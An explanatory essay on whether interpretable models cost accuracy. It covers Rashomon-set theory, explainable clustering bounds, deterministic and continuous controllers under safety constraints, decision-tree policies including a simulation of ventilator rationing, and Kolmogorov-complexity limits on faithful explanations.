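*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) proves this last step under two main assumptions. First, the loss, which measures how badly a model does, must change gradually, so that the losses of two models a distance δ apart differ by at most K times δ. Second, every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model within distance δ. The set then contains at least as many simple models as the number of separate balls of radius δ that fit inside it. For example, suppose K is 1, δ is 0.01, and the designer accepts any loss within 0.02 of the best. Every model whose loss is within 0.01 of the best then has a simple neighbour that she would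 also accept.

This result depends mainly on the assumption about neighbours. The best model is in the Rashomon set, so it has a simple neighbour whose loss is at most Kδ higher, even if the set is small. A large set contains many good simple models to choose from, and it can help when the neighbours are too far away for this bound to be useful.

Semenova and colleagues also consider a simple class of models drawn at random from a complex one. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are nearly optimal, a random selection of 526 is enough to give the designer a 99% chance of coming close to the best complex model using only that selection. If only 0.1% are nearly optimal, the designer needs 5,156. They acknowledge that nobody chooses simple models this way, but simple models may be spread out roughly as a random selection would be.

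Rudin and colleagues consider the neighbour assumption reasonable for trees, because shallow trees approximate deeper ones well as long as the deeper ones don't overfit. But Semenova and colleagues concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify for the range of methods and datasets people use. As an indirect check, they suggest running several standard methods on the same data. If very different methods perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

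Loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO pass this check. FICO released them for a competition on explaining opaque models. According to Rudin and colleagues, the organisers thought that no model could be both accurate and interpretable. Boosted trees, which combine many small trees, predicted defaults with 72.3% accuracy, an eight-layer neural network with 72.2%, and a single tree with seven leaves with about 72%. An interpretable additive model had the highest average, 73.8%, but accuracy varied by about two points between test samples, so the ranking means little. The models also relied on different factors, which suggests that they had not all found the same rule.

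Recent comparisons more often find a small loss of accuracy than no loss. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tests a system for allocating kidneys from deceased donors that decides 93.5% of cases with interpretable rules. Its decisions cost 9.1% more on average than those of XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees. Almost none of the extra cost came from the cases where the rules' outputs were most certain. That pattern may matter more to a hospital than the average, because it shows which decisions to send to a doctor or a more complex model.

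*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) describes a compact model that has 14 to 28 times fewer components than its larger rivals and closes much but not all of the accuracy gap. The explainable boosting machine, an additive model that many researchers class as interpretable, had the best average rank in that comparison, but it used 3,273 table entries. Whether interpretability reduced accuracy on these datasets therefore depends on whether a person can follow a model of that size.

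*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods with one another on 216 datasets. No method was consistently ahead at sorting cases into two categories, which is consistent with the idea that many models do about equally well. When the task was to predict a quantity, the methods ranked clearly, with explainable boosting machines and *symbolic regression*, a search for a formula that fits the data, at the top. Advice to "use an interpretable model" is therefore incomplete for such tasks, because a poor choice of interpretable model can reduce accuracy.

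### Tasks where simple models fall short

Noise alone doesn't guarantee that a good simple model exists. Suppose a person answers twenty yes-or-no questions, and the outcome is positive if the number of yes answers is even. If all combinations of answers are equally likely, a decision tree with at most eight leaves is right only half the time, because it uses at most seven of a person's answers and the rest are equally likely to make the total even or odd. A perfect tree needs about a million leaves. If random noise reverses the outcome in 20% of cases, the best possible accuracy drops from 100% to 80%, but the small tree is still right only half the time.

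This example violates the neighbour assumption, because no small tree is close to the correct rule. Rudin's 2025 restatement includes the same condition, requiring that the simpler class represent the complex one well enough and that there be enough noise to produce many good models. The loss of accuracy also depends on which class of models the designer allows. "Count the yes answers and check whether the total is even" is a readable rule, so a designer who allows only small trees loses 50 points of accuracy, or 30 with noise, while one who also allows counting loses none.

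Noise is not necessary for many different methods to do well. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the correct label is almost never in doubt, and nearly every method does well. Rudin and colleagues attribute this to the large differences between the digits, which allow many different boundaries to separate them.

Most image tasks are harder than that. Rudin classes computer vision and language as non-noisy problems, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair, and accepts that very complex networks dominate there. She also writes that such networks have made little progress on many noisy problems "because they can't." This claim goes further than the theorem, which depends on assumptions that people usually can't check. The kidney results also suggest that complex models sometimes keep a modest advantage.

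Language is an awkward case for this division. Identifying an article's topic from its text may involve little noise, but large language models learn by predicting the next word, which is a noisy task because the preceding words rarely determine it. Complex networks are still far better at this task than any model that fits on a page. The error decomposition plausibly explains this. Developers have so much text that estimation error is a smaller concern, while a very simple model of language has enormous approximation error. More generally, the argument from noise should weaken as datasets grow, because it depends on the designer having too little data to use a complex model well.

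Barbiero (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, argues that even for language the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy comes from how people design models. He derives a set of mathematical symmetries that an interpretable model should have, builds language models that have them, and finds that they match equivalent opaque models. This is good evidence that some forms of interpretability don't reduce accuracy. But a model can have these symmetries and still be too large to read in full, so the result doesn't contradict the view that a page-sized model of language would perform badly.

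### Copying a model that already exists

A company may already use a complex model and want a simple one that makes the same decisions. This is harder than predicting the outcomes, even when the data are noisy. The complex model always gives the same answer for the same input, so the simple model has to fit targets that contain no noise. Rudin and colleagues note that the Rashomon set can then be extremely small, and that copying a fixed model generally involves a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy even when predicting real outcomes does not.

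Suppose a complex model and a small tree each predict loan defaults with 72% accuracy. Each is wrong about 28% of applicants, but they may be wrong about different ones. If their mistakes never overlap, they disagree about 56% of applicants. The bank could replace the complex model with the tree and lose no accuracy, but the tree would describe the complex model's decisions very poorly. To make it describe them better, the bank would have to add branches that reproduce the complex model's mistakes as well as its correct predictions.

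A bank that needs to explain its decisions should try fitting a simple model to the outcomes before explaining a complex one. If the simple model is accurate enough, the bank can use it directly and doesn't need to build one that imitates the complex model.

### A proved price: clusters described by a tree

*Clustering* means sorting data into groups of similar items, such as customers with similar habits. In *k-medians* clustering, the designer picks k centres and assigns each item to the nearest one, aiming to minimise the total distance from the items to their centres. The distance between two points is the sum of their differences in each measurement. The boundaries between groups may depend on complicated combinations of measurements. To make the groups easier to explain, the designer can require a *threshold tree*, in which every branch splits the data by whether a single measurement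 is above some value and each of the k leaves is one group. One group could be customers over 40 who spend less than £50 a month.

In *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023) define the price of this requirement as the cost of the best clustering by a threshold tree divided by the cost of the best clustering of any kind, on the worst possible dataset. For k-medians, they prove that the price is at most 1 + H(k−1), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. This bound is 2 for two clusters, about 3.83 for ten and about 8.5 for a thousand.

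A simple algorithm achieves this bound on average. It starts from an ordinary clustering and splits the items at a threshold chosen uniformly at random from those that separate at least two centres. It repeats this within each part until every part contains one centre. Some items end up apart from their original centre, so the clusters fit the data less closely.

A single customer shows where H comes from. Suppose she is at distance 1 from her own centre and 1,000 from each of nine others, and each centre differs from her in a different measurement. A random cut separates her from a given centre with probability proportional to its distance, so the chance that the first cut separates her from her own centre is 1 in 9,001. That would increase her distance to her assigned centre by about 1,000, so the expected increase is about 1/9. Otherwise the cut removes one of the distant centres, eight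 of them remain, and the next cut adds about 1/8 in expectation. Adding all these increases to her original distance of 1 gives an expected distance of about 1 + 1/9 + 1/8 + … + 1/2 + 1, or 3.83. The difficult part of the proof by Gupta and colleagues is showing that no other arrangement of centres is worse.

No algorithm for building threshold trees can guarantee a factor much below 1 + H(k−1) on every dataset. Gupta and colleagues construct datasets on which every threshold tree has a clustering cost at least about ln k times that of the best unrestricted clustering, and for large k this factor is nearly the same as 1 + H(k−1). In their construction, one centre is at the origin and the tree has to separate it from all the others, but each cut that does so also separates an item from that centre.

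The ratio is much higher for *k-means*, the more common version, which adds up squared distances and so penalises a misplaced item more heavily. Gupta and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most of the order k · ln ln k, and earlier work had shown that it can be of the order k. The gap between these bounds is small, since ln ln k is below 2 even for a thousand clusters.

*Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports that an AI research agent proved two extensions of these theorems. The first is that a method that uses no randomness achieves 1 + H(k−1) if either the number of clusters or the number of measurements is fixed. The second is that explainable clustering can also protect the privacy of the people in the data, with almost the same guarantees on cluster quality.

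On real datasets, the loss ranges from nothing to most of the clustering's value. In *SPEX*, Argov and Wagner (2025) compare clusterings with each dataset's known categories, using a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. For measurements of breast tumours, k-means scored 0.49 and a threshold tree reproduced it exactly. For dried beans, the score fell from 0.57 to 0.56. But for photographs of ten kinds of object it fell from 0.64 to 0.31, and for posts to internet newsgroups from 0.50 to 0.12.

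Neural networks had converted the photographs and posts into lists of 512 or 768 numbers. Information about a picture's content is probably spread across many of these numbers, so a threshold on one of them separates the categories badly. A single number also seldom has a plain meaning. A designer who built a tree from them would therefore lose accuracy and gain little interpretability.

Argov and Wagner note that extra leaves reduce the price of explainability, and that trees whose branches may test a weighted sum of measurements can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly. The price is then zero by definition, but a branch that tests whether 0.3 times age plus 1.7 times income minus 0.8 times debt exceeds 12 does not explain much.

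### Finding the simple model

A designer may not be able to find an accurate simple model even where one exists. For clustering, Gupta and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find a threshold tree whose cost is guaranteed to be within a factor of about (ln k)/2 of the best threshold tree's cost. Some datasets may therefore have a low-cost, explainable clustering that nobody can find in a reasonable time.

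Dziugaite and Ben-David give an example in which the restriction costs no accuracy in principle. Suppose a bank's past refusals follow the rule "refuse if the applicant has high debt and a recent default, or no job and no savings, or a false address and no guarantor." A person can read this rule easily, but under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can reliably learn accurate rules of this form in time that grows only polynomially with the number of attributes.

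The task becomes manageable if the bank accepts a longer rule that makes the same decisions. The bank can rewrite the three alternatives as a list of conditions that must all hold. Each condition combines one item from every alternative, such as "high debt, or no job, or a false address." Two items in each alternative give eight conditions, and five items give 125. With twenty yes-or-no attributes, there are 64,000 possible conditions. A computer can start with all of them and delete each one that is false for at least one past refusal. The remaining conditions form an accurate rule, but it may have thousands of parts.

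The longer rule may also require more data. For twenty attributes, the standard bounds on the number of examples needed are proportional to roughly 60 for the short form and 8,000 for the long form. A bank with few records but a lot of computing power might therefore still prefer to search for the short rule.

In practice these searches often succeed. The seven-leaf tree for the FICO data took 8.1 seconds to find with an algorithm that looks for the best small tree, whereas CART adds one branch at a time. Rudin and colleagues report that CART rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set, even after many attempts on different parts of the data. So some of the accuracy that people in the 1980s and 1990s thought they were losing to interpretability was lost to weak search methods. However, Billa and colleagues found that methods that explicitly optimise for small models need significantly more training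 time.

For some classes of model, computers can now list every good one. One algorithm produced the 1,365 best small decision trees for a dataset on criminal reoffending. Listing them all takes far more computation than finding a single tree, but it usually takes minutes rather than days for problems of reasonable size. The designer can then look for a tree that also meets a fairness requirement, or one in which more past offences never lower the predicted risk. If the list contains such a tree, she can use it with almost no loss of accuracy.

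## Simple rules under safety constraints

A limit on harm and a demand for simplicity each rule out some policies, and imposing both can reduce performance by more than the sum of their separate effects. This can happen even in a choice between two actions if the designer forbids randomisation. In control theory, a rule with a single sharp switch can safely perform some tasks that no gradually varying rule can. For some other tasks, small rules do nearly as well as complex ones, and the main difficulty is finding them.

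### Forbidding randomisation

In the two-action example, the risky action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the safe action has neither. A *deterministic* policy always does the same thing in the same situation, so here it must take either the risky action every time or the safe action every time. Without a limit on cost, the best policy always takes the risky action, so forbidding randomisation does not reduce the reward. Limiting the average cost to 0.3 lowers the best average reward by 0.7 if the policy may randomise. If the policy must also be deterministic, it can only take the safe action, and the reward is 0. Together, the two requirements lower the best reward by 1.0, although their separate reductions add up to 0.7.

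The extra loss of 0.3 arises because the system has only two actions to choose from. The delivery robot, with three routes, earned 0.65 with randomisation and 0.6 without, so the ban on randomisation reduced its reward by only 0.05. Repetition also limits the loss. If the system faces the two-action choice ten times with a total budget of 3, it can take the risky action in the first three rounds and earn 3, as much as any randomised policy could. With a budget of 3.5, it earns 3 instead of 3.5. As long as the policy can keep count, the total loss is smaller than the reward from one risky action, however many rounds there are.

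Designers have practical reasons to want deterministic systems, which are more predictable and easier for other machines to coordinate with. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, illustrates the problem with randomness using the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

However, finding the best deterministic policy under an average budget is NP-hard, whereas a linear program can find the best randomised one. The knapsack example from McMahan's earlier work with Zhu helps to show why. If nothing in the environment is random, a deterministic policy has the same total cost in every run, so a limit on the average becomes a strict limit on every run. In the example, lowering the weight limit from 10 to 9.9 raises the price of determinism from 1 to 3.9, because the two lighter items no longer fit together.

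McMahan found an algorithm that gets as close as the designer likes to the best reward a deterministic policy can earn, without ever exceeding the budget. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the required precision. It works for limits on the average cost and for limits on the running total that must hold in every run. Unlike McMahan and Zhu's earlier method, it rounds the rewards instead of the costs. It calculates the lowest cost at which a policy can earn each level of reward, then picks the highest level that fits the budget.

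To do this, the policy keeps track of a *value demand*, the expected reward it still has to collect. Suppose the demand is 5, and an action gives a reward of 1 now and leads to state A or state B with equal probability. The demands in A and B must average at least 4. They could be 4 in both states, or 8 in A and 0 in B if reward is less risky to collect in A. Finding the least risky split is a kind of knapsack problem, which the algorithm solves approximately by going through the possible next states one at a time.

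The resulting policy is deterministic but not especially simple, because to predict what it will do, a person has to know both the state and the current demand, which changes at every step. The method doesn't work for a limit on the probability of harm, or for several limits at once. Earlier proofs show that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient approximation exists in general for those cases.

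In many physical systems, forbidding randomisation does not reduce the achievable reward. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) studies systems whose states, such as position and speed, vary continuously. If every exact state has zero probability, deterministic policies can achieve every combination of expected reward and expected cost that randomised policies can. This assumption is mild for most machines, because small random disturbances affect their movements. Finding the best deterministic policy may still be hard, and the guarantees for the paper's algorithm need further assumptions about the shape of the problem.

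The result holds because the state can supply the randomness. Suppose a sensor reading is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the outcome. The rule "take the risky action if the reading is below 0.3" is deterministic, and its average reward and average cost are both 0.3.

A hospital could do something similar with registration numbers. If a treatment has the same reward and cost as the risky action, the hospital could treat only patients whose number ends in 0, 1 or 2. This rule is deterministic, meets the budget, and can be followed by anyone. But it gives no reason for treating one patient and not the next. It works like a lottery, except that people who know the rule can manipulate it by choosing who gets which number.

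A deterministic system is repeatable but not necessarily interpretable. Nobody can take in a deterministic table with a million entries, but a random rule such as "take the risky action 30% of the time" is easy to understand. A designer who forbids randomisation to make a system explainable may therefore lose reward and still have a system she cannot explain.

### Getting past an obstacle

Engineers often prefer a controller that is *memoryless*, meaning its action depends only on the current state, and *continuous*, meaning its action changes gradually as the state changes. Such a controller avoids jerky motion, and its behaviour in one state is a good guide to its behaviour in nearby states. But no controller of this kind can take a robot around an obstacle to its goal from every starting point.

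Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, gives the example of a dog that wants to reach a motionless cat on the far side of a rectangular obstacle. From some positions the dog should pass on the left, and from others on the right. Somewhere between these positions, a tiny change in where the dog starts has to change which side it chooses.

If dogs start at every point on a closed loop around the obstacle, a continuous rule can move and stretch the loop but never break it, because dogs that start close together stay close together for any fixed length of time. If every dog reaches the cat, the whole loop eventually shrinks into a small area around the cat. But the loop can't do this without breaking or crossing the obstacle, just as a rubber band around a post can't shrink to a point beside the post without breaking or passing through it. So under any continuous rule, at least one dog on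 the loop hits the obstacle or never reaches the cat.

Sontag derives the result from a theorem of John Milnor. The set of points from which a continuous rule reliably reaches a goal must have the same shape as ordinary space without holes, apart from smooth stretching. A plane with a rectangle removed has a hole, so no continuous rule can reliably reach the goal from every point in it. The argument doesn't depend on the size of the obstacle or the power of the robot's motors. It also applies to a neural network of any size, as long as the network has no memory and its output varies continuously with the robot's position.

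A continuous rule can still bring a robot to its goal from almost every starting point. Wang and Tayebi (2024) explain in *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* that each round obstacle creates at least one *saddle point*, where the robot comes to rest without reaching the goal. The slightest push would send it off to one side. Only an extremely thin set of starting points leads to the saddle point, so a robot is very unlikely to start at one of them. But a robot that starts nearby may slow down for a long time before it moves to one side.

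The simple rule "if you are left of the centre line, pass on the left, otherwise pass on the right" avoids the problem because its action changes abruptly at the line. But a robot near the line with a slightly inaccurate position sensor may keep changing direction.

Wang and Tayebi solve the problem with a controller that stores its current plan. Each plan has a score, which falls as the robot approaches the goal, and the controller switches plans only if another plan's score is lower by at least a fixed margin. With a starting score of 10 and a margin of 1, it can switch at most ten times. They design the scores so that wherever one plan would leave the robot stuck, another plan's score is lower by more than the margin. The robot therefore reaches the goal from every starting point. They can also make the motor commands change smoothly, because only the stored plan has to change abruptly.

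Letting a continuous rule change over time is not enough to get around the obstacle, because the rubber-band argument covers such rules too. It can help with another problem Sontag describes, bringing a shopping cart to a given position and orientation. The cart can't roll sideways, but it can reach a place beside it by turning and driving. Roger Brockett proved in 1983 that a continuous memoryless rule can bring a system reliably to rest at a point only if the system can produce small velocities in every direction near that point. The cart does not meet this condition even in an empty car park, but a continuous rule that changes over time can park it.

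Safety can also require a jump when the system has no goal to reach. An example in *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (de Sa and Ames, 2026) amounts to a boat on a round pond. A current pushes the boat away from the centre, and the motor always runs at full power, so the controller chooses only which way it pushes. At the edge, the motor is just strong enough to hold the boat still, and only if it pushes straight towards the centre. If the motor's direction varied continuously across the pond, its pushes would form a continuous pattern of arrows that all point inwards at the edge. By a theorem in topology, some arrow in such a pattern must have length zero, which is impossible for a motor that never stops. Always pushing towards the centre keeps the boat safe, but the direction then has to jump at the centre.

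De Sa and Ames prove general tests of this kind for safe regions that are closed, bounded and have a nonzero *Euler characteristic*. For a connected flat region, this number is one minus the number of holes, so it is 1 for a room without pillars, 0 with one pillar and −1 with two. The tests therefore don't apply to a room with exactly one pillar, where a robot that can never stop could stay safe by circling the pillar forever. If the robot also has to reach a goal in that room, the rubber-band argument still applies.

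A system that fails one of these tests has no continuous safe controller of the relevant kind, but passing doesn't guarantee that one exists. Kvalheim and Koditschek (2021), in *Necessary Conditions for Feedback Stabilization and Safety*, derived similar tests for a wider range of sets, partly to spare engineers long computer searches for controllers that can't exist.

Memory and switching don't resolve every conflict between safety and a goal. Meng and Liu (2026), in *Characterization of Safe Stabilization and Control Lyapunov–Barrier Functions via Zubov Equation Formulation*, point out that a system may be able to reach its goal and to stay safe, but not with the same sequence of actions. For example, a robot might be safe standing still, while every route to its goal crosses a forbidden area. No controller, however complex, can then do both, so the feasible set is empty. When the two requirements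 conflict, engineers usually keep the safety constraint and pursue the goal as far as the constraint allows.

### Small decision trees

A decision tree jumps from one action to another at every threshold, so the obstacle theorem doesn't apply to it. For mazes, small trees can be optimal. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) prove this in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* for an agent that has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible, among box-shaped obstacles whose sides line up with the directions of movement. With k obstacles in d dimensions, some tree of depth log k + 2^d, up to constant factors, gives an optimal policy. Each branch may test a weighted sum of the coordinates. Bumping into an obstacle wastes a step, so the optimal policy also avoids every collision.

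In two dimensions, the proof extends the sides of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze and adds a horizontal and a vertical line through the goal. These lines cut the maze into rectangular cells, each either entirely inside an obstacle or free of obstacles. From any free cell, there is a shortest route to the goal that goes to one of the cell's corners and then from corner to corner. The tree therefore only has to find the agent's cell and pick the best of its four corners. With 100 obstacles, there are 201 lines in each direction. Eight yes-or-no questions locate the agent between two vertical lines, eight more locate it between two horizontal ones, and three comparisons find the best corner.

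Nineteen questions are few enough for a person to follow how the tree reached any one decision. But the lines create about 40,000 cells, and this construction gives each free cell its own branch, so nobody could read the whole tree. Whether mazes have no trade-off therefore depends on whether interpretability means short paths through the tree or a small tree. The number of corners per cell also doubles with each dimension, reaching 1,024 in ten dimensions. The proof covers moves that sometimes fail and leave the agent in place, but not moves that send it in the wrong direction.

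Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, tested decision trees small enough to read in full, with at most seven questions and eight leaves, on 13 standard problems, including blackjack, traffic lights and stock control. To find the tree with the highest expected reward, they took the linear program for the best policy and added constraints that require the policy to be a valid tree. In eight of the 13 problems, the small tree came close to the best policy of any kind. For navigation through a three-dimensional grid, a tree with seven questions did as well as a tree with 68 questions that copied the optimal policy exactly.

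These problems have only 16 to 2,424 states, but some still had a substantial gap. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best policy scores 1, the small tree scored 0.52 for a tiger chasing an antelope and 0.70 for one version of a computer maintenance problem. After two hours, the search had not proved that either tree was the best of its size, so part of the gap may come from an incomplete search. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) reports searches about ten times faster. Its method breaks the problem into smaller pieces by alternating between evaluating the current tree and looking for a better one.

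Many designers instead train a complex policy and then fit a small tree to its decisions. This can work badly even if the complex policy is optimal. Suppose the fastest route through a city has ten turns, while a slightly slower one follows a single main road. A driver who can remember only three instructions should take the main road, because the first three turns of the fastest route would leave her lost.

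Vos and Verwer found the same problem on a frozen lake with 144 squares, where the agent has to avoid holes and often slips sideways. A tree that imitated the optimal policy scored 0.19, while a tree of the same size that they optimised directly scored 0.68. The imitating tree used some of its few leaves to copy the optimal policy's actions on the right side of the lake. The agent never reached that side under the tree's simpler policy, and the tree had too few other leaves to steer it around the holes on the left.

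Imitation is still sometimes the better choice. At tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, the largest of the 13 problems, it scored 0.80, while direct search had reached only 0.43 after two hours. Imitation can also learn from a simulator, without the complete description of the environment that direct search needs. A designer who mainly wants readable safety rules can instead keep the complex policy and add a simple rule, called a shield, that blocks its dangerous actions.

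Finding the best small decision tree can be hard even if the system makes only one decision. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is the same problem as finding the best classification tree, which is NP-hard. A sequence of decisions adds another difficulty, because the best tree may have to depend on past events.

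Suppose a small decision tree puts two illnesses in the same leaf and must therefore treat them alike. Drug A cures only the first illness, and drug B cures only the second. Half the patients had an earlier operation, and 80% of them have the first illness, compared with 20% of the rest. A tree that ignores the patient's history cures half of all patients, whichever drug it gives. A tree that gives drug A after an operation and drug B otherwise cures 80%. A policy that could treat each illness separately would cure everyone and would not need the history. Limiting the size of the tree therefore creates a need for memory, which complicates the rule in another way.

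### Rationing ventilators

Grand-Clément and colleagues applied tree policies to ventilator rationing, where mistakes can kill patients. In the spring of 2020, hospitals in several countries feared running out of ventilators for COVID-19 patients. New York State had written rules for such a shortage in 2015. These rules rely on the SOFA score, which rises as more of a patient's organs fail or as they fail more severely. Doctors would apply them when a patient first needs a ventilator, and again after 48 and 120 hours.

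The researchers had the records of 807 patients put on ventilators at a hospital group in the Bronx. They built a model of how patients' conditions change and used it to compute a small tree for each of the three decision times. Modelling all the patients who share a stock of ventilators would have been too complicated, so they considered one patient at a time and added a penalty for longer use, much like the one that can replace a budget in a constrained Markov decision process.

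Their algorithm builds a tree for each decision, starting with the last and working backwards, so that each tree accounts for the simplified decisions that will follow it. Fitting each tree to the unrestricted optimal policy instead could keep a patient on a ventilator because that policy would handle her case well later, even though the simpler tree used at that point would not. To keep the trees practical, the algorithm ignores patients' earlier history, so it may miss the best tree policy.

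The hospitals never ran out of ventilators, so the researchers simulated a shortage by replaying the records with a smaller supply. The results below are averages for a supply of 180 ventilators, assuming that nearly every patient refused one would die.

| Rule | Deaths | Deaths due to the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| No shortage | 543 | 0 |
| Best policy in the model, without a limit on complexity | 568.5 | 25.5 |
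| Small trees | 574.1 | 31.1 |
| New York State rules | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |

Using small trees therefore led to between five and six more deaths than the unrestricted policy, but still saved about nine more patients than the official rules. These figures are uncertain because the simulation replayed the same patients that the researchers had used to build the model, which favours both new policies over rules written five years earlier. It probably favours the unrestricted policy most, since a more flexible policy can fit chance patterns in the data more closely, so the true difference between the two new policies may be smaller. The unrestricted policy is also optimal only in the model that considers one patient at a time, and a better policy might exist for the whole hospital.

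Under the tree policy, if ventilators run out, the hospital refuses them to new patients with a SOFA score of 11 or more and withdraws them from patients who score 10 or more at a later check. The New York rules exclude more people, including some with scores above 7 who aren't improving. When patients first arrive, these rules would also have done more harm than excluding patients at random, since more than 40% of those turned away survived on a ventilator, compared with about 33% of all patients.

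More complicated trees didn't save more lives. Adding other illnesses and personal details left the number of deaths about the same, and adding only age increased it. About 234 patients on average were refused ventilators under the tree that used age, compared with 192 under the tree that used only the SOFA score. Adding details to the model left fewer patients of each kind from whom to estimate what would happen next, so the estimates became less accurate. Ethicists disagree about whether age should count in such decisions, and excluding patients for illnesses such as diabetes could worsen existing inequalities. In this simulation, a hospital could leave out both age and other illnesses without losing more lives.

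## Whether an explanation can be both short and completely faithful

A doctor can read an entire ventilator decision tree, so it needs no separate explanation. A company that already uses a large neural network may want an explanation that is short enough to read and agrees with the network on every input. Whether one exists depends on how far the network's behaviour can be compressed. If it can't be compressed much, every short explanation is wrong for some inputs, although the errors may be too rare to matter in practice.

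### The shortest exact explanation

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million repetitions of "01" take up two million characters but have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. For a decision system, the program has to compute the system's output for every possible input. The choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, since a program can start with a translator for another language.

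Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on the form an explanation takes, so a limit on it applies to trees, formulas and plain English alike. For example, a rule that checks for an even number of yes answers needs an enormous decision tree, but its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler system g that imitates the original system f. Writing K for Kolmogorov complexity, he defines two functions:

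- ε(k) is the smallest error of any explanation g with K(g) ≤ k.
- κ(δ) is the smallest K(g) of any explanation g whose error is at most δ.

A designer who has room for k bits can use the first to find how accurate the explanation can be, and one who has fixed the accuracy can use the second to find how long the explanation must be. Both describe the same curve, because k bits are enough for an error of δ exactly when k is at least κ(δ).

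Rao's *complexity gap theorem* states that any explanation significantly less complex than the system disagrees with it on at least one input. Let K(f) be the length of the shortest program that computes the system f, and K(g) the same for the explanation g. If g agrees with f on every input, the shortest program for g also computes f, so K(f) is at most K(g). If K(g) is smaller than K(f), g and f must therefore differ on some input. The shortest completely faithful explanation is thus exactly as complex as the system.

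The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of complexity, and it matters only if the system's complexity is more than people can read. This looks likely for language models. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a small model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 billion bits even after heavy compression, while a person reading English day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the model would take seven years. But the file size is only an upper limit on the model's complexity, since a much shorter program might behave identically. Chaitin's theorem may make it impossible to prove that no such program exists.

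### From some error to a lot of error

Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations. He calls this a trilemma. He argues that people can take in only a limited number of bits, and that without restrictions some systems will exceed that limit in complexity. By the gap theorem, every readable explanation of such a system contains some error. Rao adds that the error stops being negligible as the gap in complexity between the system and its explanation grows.

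This last step doesn't follow. The gap theorem guarantees one disagreement, which among a million possible inputs is an error rate of one in a million. Rao supports the step with a lower bound on the worst-case error, meaning the largest disagreement on any single input. But this bound is the smallest possible difference between two different outputs, which doesn't depend on how complex the system is. For yes-or-no decisions it is always 1, whether the explanation is wrong once or every time. For a risk score recorded in steps of 0.001, it is 0.001.

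An explanation can also be far simpler than the system and still be right for almost every input. Suppose a system answers "no" to all but 1,000 of a million inputs, and the exceptions follow no pattern. There are about 2^11,400 ways to choose the exceptions, so an exact explanation usually needs about 11,400 bits. "It always answers no" needs hardly any and is right 99.9% of the time. By contrast, a system with only 11,400 possible inputs and patternless yes-or-no answers is about as complex, but a short explanation of it can do little better than guessing.

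The complexity of a system therefore doesn't determine how accurate a short explanation can be. Vereshchagin and Vitányi's *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* proves a general version of this for strings of zeros and ones, where the error is the share of positions that differ. The curve relating length to error can take a very wide range of shapes. A yes-or-no system's complete list of answers is such a string, so the result also applies to Rao's two functions if every input counts equally.

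Some systems have no short explanation that is even roughly right. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow about a million combinations of answers. Rao considers systems that assign each combination a fixed decision, chosen at random, and shows that for almost all of them, any short explanation is wrong on at least a quarter of the combinations. He states this even for explanations almost as long as the full list of decisions. That can't be right, because an explanation that lists 90% of the decisions and gives the more common answer for the rest is wrong at most 5% of the time. His proof does work for explanations up to about 18% of the length of the list, or 27,000 characters for twenty questions.

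The trilemma therefore holds in a weaker form. A regulator who allows every possible system can't promise a readable and nearly accurate explanation for each one, since some systems have none. This doesn't show whether the capable systems that people want to use also lack one. Random decisions are useless, so a useful system owes at least part of its success to regularities in the world, which a short explanation may be able to express.

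An explanation with a low error rate can still be inadequate, however. If the inputs in the earlier example are hours and the exceptions are the hours when a fire alarm sounds, "the alarm stays silent" is 99.9% accurate but leaves out the hours people want to know about.

### Explaining one region, or only the data that occur

A *global* explanation covers every input, while a *local* one covers only inputs close to a particular case. A global explanation can also be used as a local one, so the best local explanation of a given length is at least as accurate near that case as the best global one. Rao tries to work out how much shorter local explanations can be.

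He assumes that the system's output changes gradually, differing between any two inputs by at most L times the distance between them. One way to write a global explanation is to divide the space of inputs into small cells and list one output for each. Suppose each measurement runs from 0 to 1, L is 1, and the explanation may be off by 0.1. This method then needs 64 cells for two measurements and about a trillion for ten.

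That is only one method, and a system that averages ten measurements has a one-line explanation. But some gradual systems do need long ones. Dividing each of the ten measurements into four ranges gives about a million cells, and a system's output could rise or fall by 0.125 towards the centre of each one. An explanation accurate to within 0.1 must reveal the direction in every cell, which for most patterns of directions takes about a million bits, or 150,000 characters. Rao's own lower bound grows only in proportion to the number of measurements, so it doesn't establish the exponential growth that he takes it to confirm.

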